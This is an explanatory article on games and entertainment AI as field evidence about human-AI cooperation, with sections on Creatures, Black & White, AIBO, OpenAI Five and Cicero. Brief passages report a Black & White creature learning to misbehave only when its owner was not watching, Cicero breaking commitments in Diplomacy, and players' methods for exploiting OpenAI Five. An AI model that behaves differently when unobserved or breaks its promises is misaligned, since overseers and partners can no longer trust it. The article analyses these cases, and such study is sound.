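# Consumer games and entertainment products as field evidence on human-AI cooperation

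## What counts as field evidence on people and AI

Companies have sold games, robot pets and chat programs that use artificial intelligence since at least the 1990s, and millions of people have played and talked with them. To learn how people cooperate with an AI, trick it, grow fond of it or stop using it, researchers can look at how people ordinarily use these products, or they can set up a study and observe. Two cases from 2026 show how different these settings can be.

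In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) recruited 29 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to play a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Participants first sat in a simulated waiting room, as though another person might be about to join. They then played 20 short rounds with an AI partner and answered a question on whether their partner had been a human or an AI. Each participant earned $1.50 for about 15 minutes, plus three cents per dish up to another $1.50.

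In June of the same year, owners of the shooting game PUBG: Battlegrounds could start it at home and choose an AI teammate from the menu. tbreak's *PUBG's New AI Teammate Is Live* lists the menu path as Play, Arcade, Ally Duo. These players were unpaid, knew the teammate was an AI, and could quit at any time. In an interview that NVIDIA published, staff at KRAFTON, the game's developer, describe a teammate that takes spoken requests and remembers a player's name and preferred weapons between matches.

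Field evidence is data on what people do with a product in ordinary use. The PUBG data is an example. In a laboratory study, researchers recruit the participants, set the task and control the conditions. The Mechanical Turk experiment is a laboratory study in this sense, even though its participants took part online.

### Kinds of field evidence

Field evidence on consumer AI comes in seven main kinds.

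| Kind | What it consists of | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Automatic records of matches, messages, purchases and departures | What people did, on a large scale, including things they would forget or hide in an interview |
| A/B tests | Records from a live product whose maker randomly gives users different versions | Whether a change to the product caused a change in behaviour |
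| Natural experiments | Data from before and after a change that someone made for other reasons, such as an update | An estimate of the change's effect, given a sound comparison group |
| Forum posts | What users write to one another unprompted | Tricks, complaints and habits that no researcher thought to ask about |
| Donated chats | Conversations that users hand over to researchers | What the person and the AI wrote to each other, turn by turn |
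| User surveys | Answers to a researcher's or company's questions | Motives and feelings, which logs do not contain |
| Press reports | Journalists' accounts of events, company statements and interviews | That something happened, when, and how the company responded |

Who has access to field evidence matters as much as what kind of evidence it is. Companies hold the logs and run the A/B tests, and outsiders mostly learn the results only when a company chooses to publish them. Independent researchers must rely on forum posts, donated chats, surveys and press reports. These sources are good evidence that a behaviour exists but poor evidence of how common it is, since forum posts, for example, come only from the users who choose to post.

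Companies with usage logs are also tempted to measure whatever is easiest to count. The two usual figures are engagement, or how much people use a product (time spent, messages sent), and retention, the share of users who come back after a given time. Developers can't tell from either figure why someone came back, so they often combine methods. KRAFTON's staff told NVIDIA that they compared candidate versions of the teammate in live playtests and A/B tests, and used surveys and free-form comments to learn what players had noticed and cared about.

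### The difference-in-differences estimate

An A/B test randomly assigns people to versions of a product, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the product. A natural experiment has no random assignment, so the people who received an update may already have differed from everyone else, and usage may have been rising or falling anyway.

The standard remedy is the difference-in-differences estimate, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. It equals the change in the affected group minus the change in a comparison group. Suppose, to invent a case, that a chat app removes its voice feature on Android phones in March and keeps it on iPhones. Android users sent an average of 40 messages a day in February and 28 in April.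 iPhone users went from 30 to 26. The estimate is

(28 − 40) − (26 − 30) = −12 − (−4) = −8 messages a day.

Looking at Android users alone would suggest that losing the feature reduced their messages by 12, but they would probably have sent four fewer anyway. Comparing the groups in April alone would be even more misleading, because Android users were then sending two more messages than iPhone users, which would suggest that losing the feature increased messaging.

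The calculation mainly assumes "parallel trends", meaning that Android users would also have dropped by four messages if the app had kept the feature. Nobody can observe that, though analysts can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier months. The calculation also assumes that nobody reacted in advance. If the company announced the removal in January and people began leaving at once, the February figure already contains part of the effect, and Baker and colleagues would date the change from the announcement. Finally, it assumes that the change did not affect the comparison group. If iPhone users read angry posts from Android users and quit in sympathy, the estimated effect would be too small. Even if these assumptions hold, the −8 is an average for the Android users who lost the feature, and iPhone users might have reacted differently.

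### Validity and selection

Internal validity is how far a study shows that one thing caused another among the people studied. External validity is how far the result holds for other people, products and situations. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that random assignment secures only internal validity. External validity depends on how the participants came to be in the sample.

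Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, observe that randomised studies may be internally valid but often have unrepresentative participants. Observational data may resemble the population of interest more closely but are open to unmeasured confounding, in which a hidden factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. If heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than light users, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought it out. An A/B test in a live product comes closest to combining internal validity with a representative sample, though strictly its result applies only to that product's users at that time.

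Methodologists disagree about whether internal validity should take priority over external validity. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) reports that Shadish, Cook and Campbell argued for putting internal validity first because causal studies have little value without it, while a few researchers, including Manski, reject any such ranking. It also says that no design guarantees external validity, so it helps to have causal studies from several settings with different people and conditions. This is a fair reason to compare a cooking game with a commercial shooter, since a finding that holds in both does not depend on the peculiarities of either.

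Selection bias arises when the people observed differ from the people the claim is about. According to tbreak, the PUBG teammate ran only on PCs with certain NVIDIA graphics cards, so its players were people with gaming hardware who had also opted for an AI partner. Selection continues after people start using a product, because those who dislike it leave, and a log from its sixth month describes those who stayed.

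Laboratory studies also select their participants. Mechanical Turk workers are people willing to play for $1.50, and they know that someone is studying them, which can make people behave better than they would in private. McDonald and Gonzalez also dropped 6 of their 29 participants from the AI condition for doing almost nothing or for leaving the web page. Those exclusions make sense in an experiment on coordination, but in field data, a person abandoning the AI partner to do something else counts as a result.

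### Systems that keep learning and systems that do not

A learning agent is a system that acquired its behaviour through training, whether or not it keeps learning after release. Much of the training in games is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. Most products advertised with the word "learning" are frozen, meaning that the developer finishes training the system before release and nothing a customer does changes it.

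A system whose model doesn't learn during use can still seem to learn, either because it keeps records of past use or because the company updates it. KRAFTON trained the PUBG teammate's language model beforehand, and only a stored profile of the player and a record of earlier games carry over between matches. A company may also collect users' reactions, retrain its model and release a new version, so the product changes over a year although the model is fixed on any given day.

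Whether the AI partner is fixed or keeps learning determines what a change over time can show. McDonald and Gonzalez used a fixed partner, and over 20 rounds the number of dishes per round did not change significantly, but the human players came to deliver a growing share of them. Since the partner's policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) stayed the same, the players must have adapted. If the partner had kept learning, both sides could have changed, and a log of deliveries would not be enough to show which one had. A product with a fixed AI can therefore provide plenty of evidence on how people adjust to a machine, but none on how a machine adjusts to people over time.

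### The usual laboratory settings

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced Overcooked to the field. Two cooks share a kitchen where they can easily block each other. They put three onions in a pot, wait, plate the soup and serve it, repeating this as often as they can. In a test with 60 people, agents trained only with AI partners did worse overall than an agent trained with a model of human play.

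Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must help one another with a limited supply of hints. Bard (2019) proposed it as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge* because success depends on reasoning about a partner's beliefs and intentions. Researchers now use it to compare kinds of partner. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people each played with a human, a rule-based program and a trained agent. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), 241 people each rated two AI partners after four games with each, and some trained agents received higher teamwork ratings than rule-based ones.

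Economic games reduce cooperation to choices with set payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) ran a version with 234 people in *Playing Against the Machine*. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned nothing. Participants who played against the chatbot GPT-5.2 cooperated in 49% of rounds when they could not talk to it and in 84% when they could chat once before each game. Other experiments vary only the description of the partner. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), participants expected cooperation and cooperated themselves in nearly half of all cases, whether their partner was labelled "human" or "AI".

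All of these games have fixed rules, a score and an end. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that evaluation of game AI is most standardised for bounded play like this and much less settled for systems that adapt to players over long periods. They want developers to show separately for each game and its players that a system works in actual use.

### Five questions for alignment research

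Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to keep them safe and correctable. Alignment researchers might look to consumer products to help answer five questions.

1. How does an AI infer what its partner wants? *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives a small example from Overcooked. A player who dislikes onions collects only tomatoes, and the AI, whose training partners had all cared only about the score, goes on adding onions and ruins the soup. The experimenters knew about the tomatoes because they had written the preference themselves. Customers bring their own, seldom state them in full, and change their minds.

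2. What happens when user reactions become a training signal? Developers can feed ratings, replies or time spent into a reward model, a model that predicts how good an output is, and then use it to select outputs or to train another model. A reaction records that a person liked something or stayed for more of it. Whether it also did the person any good is a separate matter, and live products are where the gap between the two would have room to grow.

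3. How do people test and exploit AI? Carroll and colleagues noticed that in many games participants made little effort to cook and mostly watched the AI or got in its way. They suspected that these people, who knew they were playing with an AI, wanted to find out where it would break, and they removed those games from the main analysis. With the games left in, the human-trained agent's lead over one of its two rivals fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06, against .01 without them). Money can bring out a different sort of misuse: Anwar and Georgalos cite earlier one-off games in which people expected as much cooperation from an AI as from a human, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about taking advantage.

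4. How do attachment and trust form? Both take time, and laboratory sessions are short. The prisoner's dilemma sessions took less than 40 minutes on average, and the experimenters reset the AI before each of the seven games, so that it remembered nothing of the last one. Users of a companion app, a product whose main use is an ongoing personal or romantic relationship or role-play with a chatbot, may talk to the same character for months. That leaves far more room for anthropomorphism, the attribution of feelings, intentions or moral standing to something that is not human.

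5. What makes a system hard to withdraw? Keeping AI correctable includes being able to change it or switch it off, and the obstacle need not be the machine. Customers may have paid for it, built habits around it or come to love it, and the company may live on the income. A laboratory study cannot easily reproduce this, because it ends on schedule and the participants collect their money and go. Companies do alter and shut down products that people use every day, and when a change reaches some users and spares others, researchers have a natural experiment on what the loss did to them.

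## Creatures, Black & White and AIBO: products that learned from their owners

Unlike KRAFTON's PUBG teammate, some older products kept learning in the customer's home, with the customer as teacher. In the 1996 computer game Creatures, players raised small animals called norns. In Black & White, released by the studio Lionhead in 2001, the player was a god who raised a giant animal. Creatures had sold 600,000 copies by October 1998, according to Times Higher Education, and the Black & White series sold an estimated 2.5 to 3 million, according to MCV's *Playing God is fun, but reigning in ambition is the real divine*.

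Both games are old, and their programs were tiny by present standards. Players still faced a problem that comes with any training by reward and punishment: the learner has to work out what the reward or punishment was for.

### How the norns learned

In Creatures the mouse pointer was a hand. Stroking a norn sent it a reward signal, and slapping it sent a punishment signal. Grand, Cliff and Malhotra (1996), in *Creatures*, describe a norn's brain as a neural network, a web of simple units that pass signals to one another along connections of adjustable strength. It had about 1,000 units and 5,000 connections, and it turned sensations into actions in four steps.

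1. About 128 inputs registered what the norn saw, heard and felt, including internal states such as hunger. The program did no image processing. If an object was in the norn's line of sight, the unit for that kind of object simply switched on.
2. The objects around the norn competed for its attention. It looked at the winner, and whatever it did next, it did to that object.
3. Each of 640 "concept" units fired when a particular combination of one to four inputs occurred together, such as being hungry and looking at food.
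4. The concept units fed 16 decision units, one for each thing a norn could do, such as "activate it" or "walk west". The strongest decision unit determined the action.

Learning changed the connections between concepts and decisions. Each norn had simulated chemicals that stood for drives, such as hunger or the wish to avoid pain, and two reactions turned changes in those drives into lessons:

drive raiser → drive + punishment

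drive reducer + drive → reward

Food in Creatures supplied a chemical that reacted with hunger to reduce it, so a norn got a reward from eating only when it was hungry. Norns therefore learned to eat when hungry without any help from the player, whose hand was one of several things they learned from.

A slap always comes after the act, so the designers made a connection sensitive to reward and punishment whenever it had just contributed to an action, and let the sensitivity fade exponentially. Suppose it halves every two seconds. A norn eats a poisonous plant, and the player slaps it four seconds later, just as it pushes a ball. The connections behind the push are at full sensitivity, and those behind the meal are at (1/2)² = 1/4, so the slap counts four times as heavily against pushing the ball as against eating the plant.

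Each connection also had a short-term and a long-term strength. One slap changed the short-term strength sharply and the long-term strength much less, and the short-term strength then drifted back towards the long-term one. A norn would therefore avoid a punished act at once, but a single slap would not make it avoid that act for life.

A well-timed slap still had side effects. *Even in a Very Simple Life Form Behavioral Analysis is too Simple* (2007), written by a player, reports that slapping was fairly effective at stopping unwanted behaviour but also made norns more likely to run from whatever they were looking at. The player thought this happened because slaps frightened norns, and frightened norns run away. An owner who slapped a norn for misusing a toy could therefore end up with a norn that fled from toys.

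### How the creature in Black & White learned

Wexler's *Artificial Intelligence in Games* (2002) summarises a published account of Black & White's design by Richard Evans, the game's chief AI developer. The player's animal, which the game calls "the creature", learned from the player's strokes, slaps and commands, from watching the player and the villagers, and from the results of its own actions. A hungry creature might bite a fence, find that it tasted horrible and didn't relieve its hunger, and then stop eating fences.

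The program used small neural networks to represent the creature's desires, lists of facts for its beliefs about individual objects, and decision trees for its beliefs about whole classes of objects. A decision tree reaches a conclusion through a series of questions. In Evans's example, the creature has attacked nine towns and the player has responded to each attack, with the harshest response scored as −1.0.

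| Town | Defence | Tribe | Player's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Weak | Celtic | −1.0 |
| Friendly | Weak | Aztec | −1.0 |
| Friendly | Medium | Greek | −1.0 |
| Friendly | Strong | Norse | −1.0 |
| Enemy | Weak | Celtic | +0.4 |
| Enemy | Medium | Greek | +0.2 |
| Enemy | Medium | Aztec | 0.0 |
| Enemy | Strong | Norse | −0.2 |
| Enemy | Strong | Greek | −0.4 |

The program looks for the question that best sorts these episodes into groups with similar feedback. "Friendly or enemy?" does this well, because all four attacks on friendly towns earned −1.0 and the five on enemy towns averaged zero. Splitting on defence first would group some of the −1.0 attacks with attacks that earned better feedback. Defence is more useful as the second question, because among the enemy towns the weak one earned praise and the strong ones earned punishment. The two enemy towns with medium defence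 differ only in tribe, so the program splits on tribe last.

That last question is based on two attacks. The player may have cared about the difference between Greeks and Aztecs, or may just have moved the mouse a little further the first time. The program could not tell a preference from an accidental hand movement, so the creature learned to treat Greeks and Aztecs differently in either case.

### Lessons the player did not mean to teach

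Players worked out much of this by trial and error, and Wischik collected their findings in *Black&White creature training*. In one of his examples, an owner slaps a creature to stop it eating fish. The creature was hungry and on the shore, and the fish may have belonged to a fisherman. According to Wischik, the slap made the creature less inclined to eat fish, but also less inclined to eat when hungry, to take fishermen's fish or to go near the shore, and it made the creature think worse of its owner. The game displayed only the largest of these changes, in a message such as "your creature will eat less when hungry".

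Wischik's remedy is to punish and praise in varied situations. Counting each slap as −1 and each stroke as +1, a simplified tally looks like this:

| Episode | Eating fish | Eating when hungry | Eating when full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slap for eating fish when hungry | −1 | −1 | |
| Slap for eating fish when full | −1 | | −1 |
| Stroke for eating something else when hungry | | +1 | |
| Total | −2 | 0 | −1 |

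After three episodes, the objection to fish is clear and the lesson about hunger has cancelled out. The creature is still slightly reluctant to eat when full, but few owners would mind, since the game treats that as greed.

Without this variety, training could go badly wrong. Some owners slapped the creature whenever it relieved itself in the wrong place but never praised it for using the right one. Because all the feedback was negative, the creature could not learn that only the place was wrong. Wischik calls the result a "self-constipating creature".

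Praise and demonstration could both teach a creature something its owner did not intend. When owners handed a creature suitable food and then stroked it, it learned to eat whatever they handed it. Another creature watched its owner throw rocks into the sea, then carried a rock to the shore and placed it carefully in the water. The owner had wanted to teach it to throw, but it had copied the outcome instead.

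A player called Matt K left a well-behaved gorilla alone for nine hours and returned to find it emaciated, with a giant pile of food by the lake. It had learned to be so generous that it neglected to eat. It kept fetching fish from the lake for the village store, dying at the same spot on the way, and coming back to life in its pen to start again. Wischik thinks its owner had praised it too much for kindness and too little for eating and sleeping.

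Another player, Binro, had taught an ape not to eat pork, and the ape began sneaking off to eat it when Binro wasn't paying attention. Wischik calls this deceit and blames excessive punishment. A simpler explanation is that, if Binro slapped the ape only while watching it, the ape could have learned that pork was dangerous only at those times, with no idea of misleading anyone. The anecdote isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, since nobody recorded what the program had stored. Under either one, the punishments had taught the ape to respond to whether Binro was watching.

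Peter Molyneux, the head of Lionhead, later conceded in GameSpot's *Black & White 2 Updated Q&A* that the creature's learning system had been flawed. He promised that players of the sequel would see the creature's thoughts and could teach it specific lessons. The display did not always help. In the forum thread *Various creature questions (BW1 &2)*, a player trying to stop a creature from picking up trees complained that its thought bubble kept showing something unrelated, and asked whether to punish it anyway. Someone replied that the bubble showed only the creature's latest thought, but that owners in the sequel could also select any past action and reward or scold the creature for it. This solved the problem of timing, but the creature still had to work out what was wrong with the action, which is where the owner of the fish-eater had run into trouble.

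### Cruelty to artificial animals

The creature in Black & White was originally going to be a human. Molyneux explained in GameSpot's *Black & White Updated Q&A* that hitting or stroking humans felt strange, so the developers replaced them with animals. Players openly discussed how hard to hit their creatures. According to the tips Wischik collected, severe beatings make a creature resentful and violent but also toughen it for combat. One suggested cure for a timid creature is to punish its fear until it cries, then comfort it if the owner still wants its affection. Most of this violence had a practical purpose within the game.

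Some Creatures players hurt norns for fun, and other players fought them over it. The dispute started when someone posted on the game's newsgroup about beating norns for no reason. A player calling himself the AntiNorn then set up a website, Tortured Norns, with pictures of abused norns and copies to download. Frauenfelder, in *Artificial Life*, reprints his December 1998 Wired.com interview with the AntiNorn, who was in his late twenties and served in the US Navy. The AntiNorn said he had meant to keep the site up for only a few days to see how people would react, but carried on because the response was enormous. He said he enjoyed torturing norns, but also breeding, teaching and even rehabilitating them.

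He received death threats, including one that described in detail how its sender would chain him up, beat him and starve him. He said most of the threats came from children aged 12 to 16. The coordinator of another fan site gathered 60 signatures on a petition to remove Tortured Norns from a ring of linked Creatures websites, arguing that the pages were emotional abuse of the children who came across them. Others downloaded the injured norns, nursed them back to health and offered them for adoption on their own sites.

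Players disagreed about what was wrong with the torture. According to the fan-written Creatures Wiki, a group called Equal Rights For Norns protested on the animals' behalf, and the newsgroup debated whether norns were alive. A minority worried more about the players than the norns, and feared that torturing artificial animals would make people more willing to hurt real ones. Some also argued that torture differed from ordinary discipline only in degree, since probably every owner had slapped a norn at some point.

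We can't tell from this how common either cruelty or outrage was. Sixty signatures against 600,000 copies sold is one in 10,000, but most buyers probably never heard of the petition. The AntiNorn was also performing for an audience, so his site is better evidence about provoking Creatures fans than about what people do to artificial animals in private. The threats and rescues are more informative, because some players cared enough about the norns to threaten a person over them, and others spent their evenings helping norns recover. Companies now make rules about how people treat AI. Business Standard reported that in October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its AI models.

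### The AIBO forum study

AIBO, Sony's metal-skinned robot dog, cost about $1,000 in 2002. It used sensors and software to respond to people and, within limits, to learn from them. To find out how owners thought of it, Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003), in *Hardware companions?*, analysed 6,438 spontaneous postings from three online AIBO forums. According to *Robotic Pets in Human Lives* (Melson, Kahn and colleagues, 2009), 182 adult owners wrote the postings. Friedman and colleagues sorted members' statements into five categories, and a member could count under several.

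| What the member's postings expressed | Share of members |
|---|---|
| AIBO is a piece of technology | 75% |
| AIBO has lifelike qualities | 49% |
| AIBO has mental states | 60% |
| The member has a social rapport with AIBO | 59% |
| AIBO has moral standing: it deserves respect, has rights or can be held accountable | Seldom |

The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* reports that fewer than 10% of owners thought AIBO had rights or could be blamed.

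The first four shares add up to 243%, so members expressed an average of about 2.4 of these views. Since 75% wrote of AIBO as technology and 60% wrote of its mental states, at least 35% must have done both (75 + 60 − 100). By the same arithmetic, at least 24% wrote of it both as technology and as lifelike. At least a fifth of the members must have expressed three or four of the views, because otherwise the four shares would have added up to less than 240%.

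These views conflict less than they seem to. An owner can say "It has a battery" about what AIBO is made of and "he's a good companion" about what living with it is like. Melson and colleagues describe such views as hybrid, with owners placing AIBO somewhere between a machine and an animal. Some of the language is also figurative. People say that a car "doesn't want to start" without believing that it has wants, and counting phrases cannot always separate such talk from belief. Grand and his co-designers had the same trouble with norns, which seemed to cooperate when playing with a ball. They could not tell how much of the cooperation was genuine and how much came from the observer's tendency to anthropomorphize. Still, some AIBO owners plainly meant what they wrote, including one who cared about AIBO "as a pal, not as a cool piece of technology".

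People treated AIBO like a dog even when they knew it was a machine. The University of Washington's *Researchers studying whether a robot dog is kids best friend* (2002) describes a related study in which 80 children aged three to five each spent 40 minutes in sessions with AIBO. The children tossed, squashed and sat on a stuffed dog used for comparison, but tended to touch AIBO gently and stroke its back. Even young children knew that AIBO was not alive. This evidence comes from behaviour, so it avoids the problem that people may be speaking figuratively. The gentleness could partly reflect caution with an adult's expensive machine while researchers looked on.

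The low figure for moral standing is harder to interpret, as Melson and colleagues acknowledge. Forum members wrote about whatever came up, so not mentioning a robot's rights doesn't mean they denied them. According to the Creatures Wiki, the torture dispute focused attention on whether norns were alive in a way that had perhaps been missing before. With no equivalent of AntiNorn, AIBO forum members may have had little reason to raise the subject. Kahn and Friedman took the result more at face value. They worried that owners, especially children, would accept companionship from a robot without the duties that a real animal imposes, since nobody has to feed AIBO and a family going skiing can leave it in a closet.

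The shares also depend on how much people wrote. Members averaged about 35 postings, and someone who posts 100 times has far more chances to mention AIBO's moods than someone who posts twice. Because the study pooled each member's postings, views counted as held together may have been posted weeks apart.

The sample excludes owners who never posted. Some may have tired of the robot within a week, while others may have been devoted to it but unwilling to discuss it with strangers, especially on a forum dominated by enthusiasts. The 60% who wrote of mental states could therefore be well above or well below the figure for all owners. To narrow that range, researchers would have needed to survey a random sample of Sony's customers rather than collect more postings from the same forums.

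## OpenAI Five, Cicero and Gran Turismo Sophy: agents trained to win, playing among people

Norns and AIBOs learned some of their behaviour from their owners, but the game-playing agents that OpenAI, Meta, Tencent and Sony later built finished learning before the public played with or against them. Their developers trained them mainly to win, so most of the published figures are about winning. These figures show how people probe a strong opponent for weaknesses, but there is much less evidence on what such an agent is like as a partner.

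### OpenAI Five against the public

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Each player controls one "hero", and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the other team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a system, OpenAI Five, to play it. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes. Over ten months, they played 80% of their training games against the latest version of themselves and 20% against older versions. The reward depended on winning and on intermediate signs of success, such as collecting resources, minus whatever the other team earned. In April 2019, the system beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in a reduced version of the game with 17 of its 117 heroes.

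Five days later, OpenAI opened the system to everyone from 18 to 21 April, in an event called Arena, to find out how far people could exploit it. Irpan (2019), a machine learning blogger, expected somebody to find a simple trick that worked, because far more people would be trying than in any exhibition match. He also quoted N0tail, one of the beaten champions, who thought his team would win "very very reliably" if it could play 50 games.

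Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games and that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times. OpenAI's counts of individual players differ. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) gives a closing total of 30,937, while Berner and colleagues thank 39,356 players.

In 3,140 of the 7,215 games that OpenAI Five won, the human players left before the end, sometimes straight after the teams had chosen their heroes. Berner and colleagues counted these games as wins for OpenAI Five because it never quits. Excluding them hardly changes the win rate, since it won 4,075 of the other 4,117 games, or 99.0%. The abandoned games matter more as evidence of how people behaved. In roughly two games out of five, the humans decided that the rest wasn't worth playing, although a few probably left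 because of a bad connection or for personal reasons.

The first human win came after 459 games, a little over six hours into the event, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. ONE Esports identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. Meanwhile, players were comparing notes on Reddit and on Discord chat servers set up for the purpose.

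One team then won ten games in a row. Luck cannot explain this: even a team with an even chance in every game would manage such a streak only once in 1,024 attempts. ONE Esports describes the method:

1. The players avoided group fights and attacked buildings along one of the map's three lanes instead.
2. They killed the small computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, that march towards each base. Buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are near, so this protected their own base.
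3. They used invisibility, which the agents handled badly, to escape ambushes and to damage buildings before running away.
4. They bought items suited to destroying buildings, and finished off the Ancient before the agents came back to defend it.

This countered the system's main strength, as Berner and colleagues describe it as relying heavily on large group battles. Teams could also repeat whatever had worked before, because they all faced the same version of OpenAI Five. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off learning for the event.

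Greg Brockman of OpenAI told GamesBeat that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect ordinary game bots. The ten-game streak doesn't contradict him, because the method behind it was repeatable but hard to carry out. The 115 players who beat the system had an average skill rating of 6,500, and most belonged to the game's top rank. Irpan was right that someone would find a method, but only 29 of 3,193 teams won a game, so skill evidently mattered more than he had expected.

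The Arena figures are good evidence about determined, well-informed attackers, but they would be a poor guide to how often OpenAI Five would fail with people who were simply playing. The Arena players knew what they faced, had been invited to break it, and had four days to try. A system on sale for years would give attackers more time, though its makers could also repair it.

### On the same team as OpenAI Five

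In Arena's cooperative mode, people and agents played on the same team. OpenAI had not trained the system to play with people; in every training game, copies of the same network had controlled all the other heroes. OpenAI wrote that it was surprised the mode worked as well as it did.

Most accounts of how players found it come from OpenAI, which reported that its testers felt supported by their bot teammates, learned from them and had fun. It also quoted the Dota 2 broadcaster Sheever, who said of an agent playing the hero Viper, "my Viper gave his life for me at some point." She joked that Viper had wrongly assumed she knew what she was doing, and that human teammates seldom believed in her like that.

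Sheever's joke may be close to the technical explanation. An agent that has only had copies of itself as teammates has had little chance to learn that a teammate might be walking into a hopeless fight by mistake. What felt to her like loyalty could have come from a lack of experience with people. This is one anecdote, and OpenAI chose which remarks to publish, so it cannot settle the question.

Engadget's totals include 35,466 cooperative games with OpenAI Five, almost five times the number of competitive ones, but this ratio is a poor guide to how much people preferred having the system on their side. A competitive game needed five people to fill the human team, while agents took some of the places in a cooperative one. The difference in the number of players is much smaller, with WIN.gg reporting 18,689 for cooperative mode and 15,019 for competitive mode. Some people will also have chosen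 cooperative mode because they couldn't find four friends or didn't want to lose.

None of these figures measures how good a teammate OpenAI Five was. When a player asked about this in a Reddit question session, a member of the OpenAI team answered that they had not yet fully researched how the system behaved in cooperative mode and hoped Arena would provide data. In discussing Arena, Berner and colleagues cover only the competitive games. To learn about teamwork, researchers would have needed to know, for instance, whether people played better beside an agent than beside a stranger of equal skill, whether they followed its lead, and whether they came back for a second cooperative game, which OpenAI's servers could have recorded without a survey.

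### How Cicero negotiated

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each running a European power just before the First World War, compete for territories called supply centres. Before each turn they negotiate in private, and then all reveal their moves at once. No agreement is binding. Players need allies because one player's army can support another's attack, but only one player can win outright, so they also need to know when to drop an ally.

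*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) presents Cicero, an agent that Meta built to play the game in ordinary English. Cicero linked negotiation to planning.

1. A planning program predicted what every player was likely to do, based on the board and on the conversations so far.
2. It chose a good move for Cicero, and also a move that it would like the other person to make. It considered only moves that the other person was fairly likely to make anyway, and picked the one that helped Cicero most. Bakhtin and colleagues call this pair of moves an "intent".
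3. A language model wrote a message to fit the intent. If the plan was for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, the message might ask Italy for support there.
4. Filters threw out messages that were nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or strategically unwise.

Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and played the latest version at the end of the turn. Its designers based its messages on the move it intended to make, partly to keep it honest. It could still break a promise if a later conversation changed its plan.

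Cicero played in an online Diplomacy league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, entered by Meta without the other players' knowledge. The league ran on webDiplomacy.net, a hobby site for playing the board game. It resembles field evidence in one respect, because people were playing in their own time, for their own reasons, against what they took to be other hobbyists. However, Cicero was not a commercial product that people had chosen to buy or subscribe to.

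Meta reports that in 40 games against 82 people, Cicero averaged more than twice the human players' score. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, so only a handful of people could have ranked above it. According to Gizmodo, the researchers saw no in-game messages suggesting that anyone suspected an AI, a question that later came up in PUBG. Meta's web page also presents Cicero as a breakthrough in cooperative AI, which is an interpretation rather than a measurement. A high score shows that Cicero won territory, but not whether it did so through its alliances or through good moves alone.

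### Whether Cicero won by cooperation or by tactics

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours, and told them that a bot was taking part. Before each round of negotiation, players entered the moves they were planning. They also marked each message they sent or received as truthful or a lie.

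This allowed a precise definition of persuasion. Suppose Germany plans to move to the North Sea, England suggests Sweden, and Germany then goes to Sweden. England has persuaded Germany, because the final move matches the suggestion and the original plan did not. A player breaks a commitment by promising a move and then not making it. A program searched all the messages for persuasion and broken commitments.

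| Sender and receiver | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages flagged as broken commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it was about half as good as a person at getting people to change their moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that it won through strategy and had not mastered the communication the game is known for.

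Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. The comparison by country is more convincing than the number of wins. Cicero ended with more supply centres than people playing the same country for all seven countries, though the margin ranged from 0.2 for Italy to 6.9 for Austria.

A second experiment had no human players. In each of 180 games, three copies of Cicero could send messages and four could not. The messages were either Cicero's normal ones, only those about moves, or random ones taken from old games. The best kind of message gained Cicero about 0.2 of a supply centre more than random messages, though the margin of error included zero. Playing as France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. Messages evidently did little for Cicero when the recipients were other copies of itself, which were also the hardest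 to persuade. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much its messages helped with people.

The persuasion figures may also understate Cicero's abilities, because its planner looked for moves that the other player was already likely to make. If Germany was planning to go to Sweden and Cicero suggested Sweden, the two coordinated successfully, but this could not count as persuasion. The measure also could not detect when Cicero had talked an ally out of changing sides. The study therefore shows that Cicero seldom changed people's minds, but it is weaker evidence that Cicero cooperated badly, since much useful cooperation consists of confirming what both sides already want to do.

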